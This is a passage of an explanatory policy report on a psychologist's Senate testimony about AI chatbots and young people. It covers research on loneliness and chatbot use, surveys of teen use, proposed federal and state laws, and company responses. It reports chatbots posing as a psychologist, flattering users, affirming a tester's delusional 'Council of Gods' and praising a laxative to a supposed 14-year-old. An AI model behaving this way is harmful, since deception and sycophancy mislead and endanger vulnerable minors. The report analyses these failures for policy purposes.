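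Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI ran the largest of these trials. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. People who chose to spend more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for differences at the start.

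But the participants chose how much extra time to spend, so the random assignment cannot show whether that time caused the loneliness. In a revised version of the paper, Fang and colleagues report no significant effects from the conditions they did assign. The study had no comparison group without a chatbot, and the participants' average age was about 40.

The business scholar Julian De Freitas and his colleagues found that AI companions can reduce loneliness about as much as interacting with a person does, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review. This conflicts with the result from the university students, possibly because a conversation with a companion relieves loneliness for a while without reducing it over several weeks. Prinstein's statement accepts that companions may reduce adults' loneliness in the short term, but says that other research finds they make it worse over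 time.

The best evidence for that long-term claim appeared after he testified. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed adults in four countries over 12 months to see whether a rise in social chatbot use came before or after a rise in loneliness. When they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, isolated people used chatbots more four months later, and people who used chatbots more felt more isolated four months later. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, disconnected people still turned to chatbots, but chatbot use did not predict less connection later.

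This fits part of Prinstein's cycle, but Folk and Dunn did not measure rejection or social skills, and they urge caution because the analysis was exploratory. Hedrih (2026) notes in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that the 2,149 participants were 40 years old on average and only 979 completed all four surveys.

Researchers at Aalto University in Finland compared Reddit posts by Replika users with posts by similar groups. The Replika users' posts contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts, according to Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*. The university calls the work one of the first causal studies of its kind. However, the 18 companion users the team interviewed often said they had started using a companion during a period of loneliness, grief or heartbreak.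 Such a crisis could explain both why people used Replika and some of their later distress. A comparison group removes that problem only if its members were going through something similar.

For adolescents, the evidence on cause and effect is still preliminary. Maheux told NPR that early data from other researchers suggest the link runs both ways, with struggling children seeking help from AI and the AI possibly making their problems worse. In research that Drexel University (2026) described, some teenagers worried that their attachments to companions were becoming unhealthy and affecting their lives offline.

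### How many young people confide in chatbots?

The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,458 American teenagers aged 13 to 17 and found that 64 percent had used a chatbot and more than one in four did so daily, according to Scientific American's *Teen AI Chatbot Use Surges, Raising Mental Health Concerns*. TechCrunch's *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support* reported that Pew found far fewer used chatbots for emotional support or advice (12 percent) or casual conversation (16 percent).

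Prinstein told the senators in writing that he had seen no population data on chatbot therapy. He relied on college students, who had told him that almost everyone they knew used AI for psychological support or treatment. Better data now show much lower use. For *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 in November 2025 for the research organisation RAND. They found that 19.2 percent had ever asked a chatbot for mental health advice. A similar survey a year earlier had found 13.1 percent, according to The Washington Times (2026).

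Among those who had sought advice, 91.7 percent called it somewhat or very helpful, though a flattering program might satisfy users even with bad advice. In the same group, 63.3 percent had told nobody that they used a chatbot this way, which supports Prinstein's worry that parents don't know what their children are doing. But the odds of using a chatbot were about 1.9 times as high for young people who had recently talked to a physician about their mental health as for those who had not, so at least some of them used chatbots in addition to professional care.

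RAND's 19.2 percent is well above Pew's 12 percent, but differences in what they counted and whom they surveyed may explain some of the gap. According to The Washington Times, RAND counted anyone who had sought help when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed. A teenager who once asked ChatGPT about exam nerves might not call that emotional support. Only 42.8 percent of RAND's users, or about 8 percent of everyone surveyed, sought advice at least monthly. RAND's survey also included people aged 18 to 21, whose odds of use were 3.65 times those of 12- to 14-year-olds, while Pew surveyed nobody over 17.

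The Jed Foundation's research shows that the wording of a question can change the result considerably. In its survey of 5,500 pupils, nearly two-thirds used AI for schoolwork and also used it as a companion or when they felt stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed. The foundation's *Youth Mental Health in the AI Era* (2026) reports that in a separate study with two partners, only 12 percent of young people with mental health struggles said they used generative AI for mental health support.

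### Prinstein's research since the hearing

Prinstein, who is also a psychologist at UNC, has since surveyed more than 2,000 middle schoolers in one US state. SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026) reports some results he gave NPR in October 2026. More than half of the children used chatbots, and in every classroom roughly two to four said they would rather interact with an AI than another child. In a class of 25, that would be 8 to 16 percent. Prinstein also said the children used chatbots for reasons "they would not share with their parents and teachers".

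The cycle he describes is about children like these, and they are young enough for researchers to follow through adolescence. So far, though, the survey shows only a preference. Some of the children may have lost interest in their classmates because of chatbots, while others may have been lonely or bullied before they used one.

Prinstein also helped convene the first conference of the AI Psychological Research Coalition, which met at UNC on 19 and 20 October 2026. The organisers expected more than 75 academics from 45 universities, and put researchers into working groups with campaigners, policy specialists, journalists and funders. In its announcement, *Landmark Conference Sets Shared Research and Policy Agenda* (2026), the coalition presents research and policy as a single agenda.

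One partner was the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI. Its chief state affairs officer, Dalia Hashad, told the conference, "We are in a public health emergency." The coalition could help organise the large longitudinal studies of adolescents that the field lacks. But its members have begun to call for policy before those studies exist, so it would help if they published their research plans in advance and released their results whether or not they favour chatbots.

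## What did Prinstein ask Congress to do, and what has been done?

Prinstein asked Congress to change how companies build chatbots, but he did not ask it to bar young people from using them. In his written statement, which the Senate Judiciary Committee published, he grouped his requests into four areas: rules for all chatbots, protection for minors, independent research, and privacy law. He made more requests when senators questioned him at the hearing and later in writing.

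### Chatbots that pose as therapists

Prinstein's proposed rules for all chatbots mainly address deception. He asked Congress to make it illegal for a chatbot to pose as a licensed professional, such as a psychologist, doctor or lawyer, or to invent credentials. Developers would have to tell users clearly and persistently that they are talking to an AI. A qualified person would have to stay involved in decisions in health care, mental health and the justice system.

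The ban in Prinstein's written proposal mentions only licensed professionals, so it might miss chatbots that call themselves therapists. Most states reserve the title "psychologist" for people with a licence, but most do not regulate "therapist" or "psychotherapist", so anyone may use those words. A chatbot that calls itself a therapist may therefore be claiming no legally recognised credential, unlike one that falsely calls itself a psychologist, although a distressed teenager would probably see no difference. Prinstein's answer to Senator Katie Britt was broader than his written proposal. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, he said chatbots "should not be able to call themselves a therapist".

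Prinstein's statement describes a Character.AI character that presented itself as a psychologist and took part in millions of chats. Before he testified, the APA had asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission to investigate. According to a footnote, it appealed to the FTC in January 2025. The FTC opened an inquiry into companion chatbots that September, before the hearing, so the testimony cannot have prompted it, though the APA's complaint may have contributed.

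### Testing and design

Prinstein asked that any AI system minors might use be independently tested before release for harm to their psychological and social development. He also wanted products to be safe by default, with the strictest privacy settings and limits on manipulative features. He asked for tools to help caregivers set boundaries, and for federal money so schools could teach pupils to question AI output.

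Testing chatbots before release could catch some dangers. Common Sense Media, for example, found that Meta AI offered appropriate crisis help in only about one in five conversations that clearly mentioned suicide or self-harm. But the loss of social skills, which worries Prinstein most, would take years to appear, and no company is likely to delay a product that long. So the tests would have to measure warning signs instead, and researchers don't yet know which ones predict lasting harm.

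When Senator Cory Booker asked whether parental controls were enough, Prinstein replied in *“Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots” Questions for the Record* (2025) that they "do not go nearly far enough". He wrote that most parents have never used the chatbots their children use and can't switch off sycophancy, which is part of the product. He wanted the law to require developers to limit sycophancy.

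Senator Adam Schiff asked how developers could detect a child who relies too much on a chatbot. Prinstein suggested that they track how long, how often and how late the child uses it, and look for signs of distress in the conversations. Parents would see a summary, such as a notice of unusually heavy use, and the child would get suggestions to take a break.

Prinstein told Schiff that a chatbot should give a user in acute crisis direct links to services run by people, but he told Booker that a qualified person should review high-risk situations and respond. ChatGPT had repeatedly referred Adam Raine to a suicide hotline, so a rule requiring only links might have changed little in his case. Human review would do more, but it would let strangers read some of a teenager's most private messages.

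At the hearing, Prinstein tried to separate his proposals from the issue of free speech. He acknowledged that the law might protect content, but told Senator Amy Klobuchar that he objected to functions, "not the content." He named likes, notifications and beauty filters on social media, and the programming that keeps people talking to chatbots and tricks them into thinking the chatbots are human.

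This distinction works better for social media than for chatbots. A platform can remove a like button without changing a post, but a chatbot uses words to flatter people and claim to be human. A rule against either would limit what the program may write, so it could face the First Amendment argument that Character Technologies made against Garcia. Limits on notifications or session length would be easier to defend as rules about functions.

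Prinstein also asked Congress to "determine who is liable when AI causes harm", but did not say who should be liable. When Booker asked about banning forced arbitration, the practice that had kept Doe out of open court, Prinstein replied that it was outside his expertise. That was a fair answer from a psychologist, but it leaves open how families would enforce the protections he wanted.

### Research and privacy

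Prinstein asked for sustained federal funding of independent longitudinal research, with researchers given access to company data. He gave Senator Chris Coons examples of possible studies. Researchers could follow varied groups of children for many years, or compare how adolescents handle a disagreement with a person and with an agreeable chatbot. They could also give chatbots descriptions of patients that differ only in race or gender and see whether the advice changes.

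For this work, researchers would need anonymised conversations, information about training data and algorithms, and, with users' consent, links to surveys or health records. This information could help show whether heavy chatbot use comes before loneliness or follows it. Coons was then developing a bill on research access to AI companies, modelled on a social media bill that the APA had endorsed.

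Prinstein wanted companies to disclose training data partly so that outsiders could check it for bias. His example was a health-care algorithm that used past spending to estimate how ill patients were. Black patients had spent less on care, so the algorithm gave them risk scores that were too low. The case is a good argument for outside audits, though the algorithm was not a chatbot. The fault lay in what its designers chose to measure, so auditors would need to examine such choices as well as the data.

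Teenagers confide in chatbots, and Prinstein warned that companies record what they say and build psychological profiles that could later affect their education, jobs or insurance. He asked Congress to ban selling minors' personal and health data from AI systems or using it commercially without approval. He also asked for a federal right to sue for victims of deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings of a person. He said that a single photograph is enough to make an abusive deepfake.

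He also proposed a right to "mental privacy", which would protect data from wearable devices and other sensors that AI can use to infer someone's mood. This is in tension with his advice to Schiff, because software that looks for distress in a child's messages also infers a mental state. His proposed ban on commercial use would allow safety monitoring, but that monitoring would require companies to analyse the messages he most wants to protect.

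### Should minors be able to use companions at all?

Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media wanted a stricter rule. When Britt asked each witness for one change, Torney answered, "Robust age assurance and no AI companions for minors." Age assurance means establishing a user's age, for example by checking an identity document or estimating age from a face. In a written statement, Torney proposed restricting under-18s' access to companion apps, companion features in other products, and chats about mental health or emotional support. Like Prinstein, Torney asked for safety tests and clear liability.

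Torney based his case for the ban on what chatbots had written to testers posing as teenagers. When one tester described a "Council of Gods" that gave advice day and night, ChatGPT called it incredible and later said it was a safe space to talk about the council. The tests show that dangerous replies were easy to get, but they don't measure how often real teenagers receive them.

Companies say that refusing to discuss mental health could harm teenagers. Torney calls this argument "false and cynical", but it deserves a better answer, because most of the young people in RAND's survey who sought mental health advice from chatbots found it helpful, and most had told nobody. If chatbots refused, some might lose the only place where they talk about their problems, and others might turn to a person. Nobody has shown which would be more common.

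A ban would also be complicated to enforce. Torney counts ChatGPT as a companion whenever someone uses it for emotional support, so OpenAI would have to detect the subject of a conversation as well as the user's age. Prinstein's approach would keep useful chatbots available, but regulators would have to decide which features are manipulative. Companies would also have to either identify which users are minors or give everyone the same default protections, and he doesn't say in his recommendations which he prefers.

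### What Congress has done

Lawmakers, mostly in the states, have since acted on several of Prinstein's requests. The table shows the measures closest to what he asked for, though his testimony may not have prompted them.

| Request | Closest measure | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and no false credentials | GUARD Act | Senate committee approved it in April 2026 |
| Independent testing | California audit law | Governor signed it in September 2026 |
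| Limits on manipulative design | New York companion law | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Clear liability | AI LEAD Act | Senators introduced it in September 2025 |
| Privacy for minors | SAFE KIDS Act | Senators introduced it in June 2026 |
| Protection from deepfakes | Senate deepfake bill | Senate committee approved it in June 2026 |

Hawley introduced the GUARD Act six weeks after the hearing. The official text, the U.S. Senate's *S. 3062* (2025), gives the bill's main purposes as age verification and disclosure. Six of the seven senators who attended the hearing sponsor it, according to the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2026* (2026).

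The GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbots to disclose that they are neither human nor professionals, according to Senator Hawley's office (*Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). Companies would face criminal penalties if their chatbots engaged in sexually explicit conduct with minors or urged them to harm themselves or commit violence. The disclosure rules match Prinstein's requests, while the ban is closer to Torney's.

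The Judiciary Committee approved the bill 22–0 on 30 April 2026, according to Ground News' *Senate panel advances bill to curb AI chatbot ‘companions’ for kids*. The campaign group Tech Oversight (2026) reported that more than 400 parents had written in support, and that Megan Garcia and Adam Raine's mother, Maria, watched the vote. The committee sent the bill to the full Senate on 11 May.

Civil liberties and privacy groups consider the bill's language too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*. One post collected by Ground News warns that the bill could require age checks even for search engines that use AI. Such checks also affect adults, because a company can't tell which users are minors without asking all of them to prove their age.

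Richard Blumenthal, the bill's leading Democratic sponsor, responded to calls to trust the industry by saying "I'm done with 'trust us,'" according to his office's *Blumenthal authored bipartisan bill protecting children from AI chatbots approved*. The failures of social media companies give him good reason to reject self-regulation, but that does not settle whether this bill covers the right products or how companies should protect the identity documents they collect.

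On liability, Durbin told the hearing that his AI LEAD Act would let people sue AI companies in federal court for harm their systems cause. He and Hawley introduced it two weeks later. In June 2026, Schiff and the Utah Republican John Curtis proposed the SAFE KIDS Act, which covers children's safety, their privacy, and emotional dependence on chatbots, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). The deepfake bill would make platforms remove AI-generated images that the person shown had not licensed, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026).

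The House and Senate also disagree about broader rules for children online. The House passed its own package on 29 June 2026 (PYMNTS, 2026, *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects*). Five weeks later, a Senate committee unanimously approved the Kids Online Safety Act (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). Blumenthal had told the September hearing that this bill would give platforms a legal duty of care and that he might add chatbot measures to it.

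Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that the committee approved three other bills the same day, and that the bills included protections against chatbots. Several senators have called the House package "toothless". The House and Senate must agree on one text before any of these measures can become law.

Another proposal, the CHATBOT Act, has drawn a different objection. Mullin (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, argues in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* that the act would impose a single approach on all parents. Settings that are safe by default would partly address this concern if parents could change them.

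### What the states have done

States have moved faster than Congress. California's SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, requires companion chatbots to disclose that they are AI and requires their operators to have a plan for responding to suicidal users. In September 2026 he signed further laws, including limits on chatbot sessions, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026).

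ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reports that new California rules require developers to assess the risks their models pose to children, show how they tried to remove those risks and submit to an independent audit. These rules come close to the testing Prinstein wanted, except that the auditors check whether a company has obeyed the law. He wanted independent experts to test the product itself for harm before its release.

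New York went further in regulating chatbot design. A law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026 bars companion chatbots from using a dozen "unsafe" features with anyone under 18. For example, they may not suggest that they are real people with emotions, flatter the child, or encourage secrecy. The state attorney general can sue for damages and seek to have a chatbot shut down.

Of the laws discussed here, this one comes closest to addressing Prinstein's complaint about sycophancy, but sycophancy is hard to define. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, told ABC News that several of the law's categories are vague. She asked "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Confirming a child's correct answer is not flattery, but warm praise for a mediocre essay might be. The ban on flattery also regulates what a chatbot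 writes, so companies could challenge it on free-speech grounds despite Prinstein's distinction between functions and content.

Technology companies have also tried to shape the state laws. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that they want wording that would exempt some of their main products. Which products the laws cover depends largely on how they define a companion. A narrow definition could leave out general chatbots like the one Adam Raine used, while a broad one could cover ordinary search and homework tools.

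The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists nearly 126 chatbot bills introduced by state lawmakers in 37 states during the year. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, Ambrose (2026) warns that conflicting state laws could burden companies without protecting children. Ambrose also opposes age verification, content restrictions and blanket bans, saying that lawmakers are copying them from ineffective social media rules. Ambrose recommends transparency, better parental controls, industry standards and safeguards aimed at documented harms.

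Prinstein also wanted transparency and tools for parents. He and Ambrose disagree mainly about how much to leave to families and companies. Ambrose has the stronger case on conflicting rules, which a single federal standard could fix. But Doe's family had used parental controls, and their experience is a reason not to rely on them, though one case is too little to judge how often they fail.

A federal standard could also weaken protection if it blocked stricter state laws. Klobuchar asked whether any of the witnesses favoured stopping states from regulating AI, and none did. She argued that state laws sometimes push Congress to act. ABC News reports that President Donald Trump has since warned states not to regulate AI. Tech Oversight says the GUARD Act would let states keep their own protections. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under existing consumer protection laws, alleging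 that ChatGPT had harmed children and deceived adults.

### What the companies have changed

Sam Altman of OpenAI published a post about teenagers' safety on the morning of the hearing, and Hawley held up a copy with evident scorn. OpenAI introduced parental controls later that month. The timing suggests the hearing put pressure on the company, but the Raines had sued three weeks before it began, and OpenAI had already said it was working on ways to involve families during a crisis.

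Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. Tech Oversight cites the company's restrictions in its case for the GUARD Act, since they suggest that a companion chatbot company can exclude minors. They are weaker evidence that a general chatbot could do the same, because ChatGPT, for example, would have to separate emotional support from homework help.

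Before the hearing, Meta said it had fixed problems in how its chatbots responded to teenagers. Common Sense Media tested them again on 12 September 2025. When a supposed 14-year-old praised a laxative, one chatbot replied that it was nice to recommend it to friends. The following month, Meta announced controls that would let parents block their teenagers' private chats with its AI characters. Those controls would depend on parents knowing about the chats, and Torney had told the senators that only 37 percent of parents knew their teenagers were using AI.
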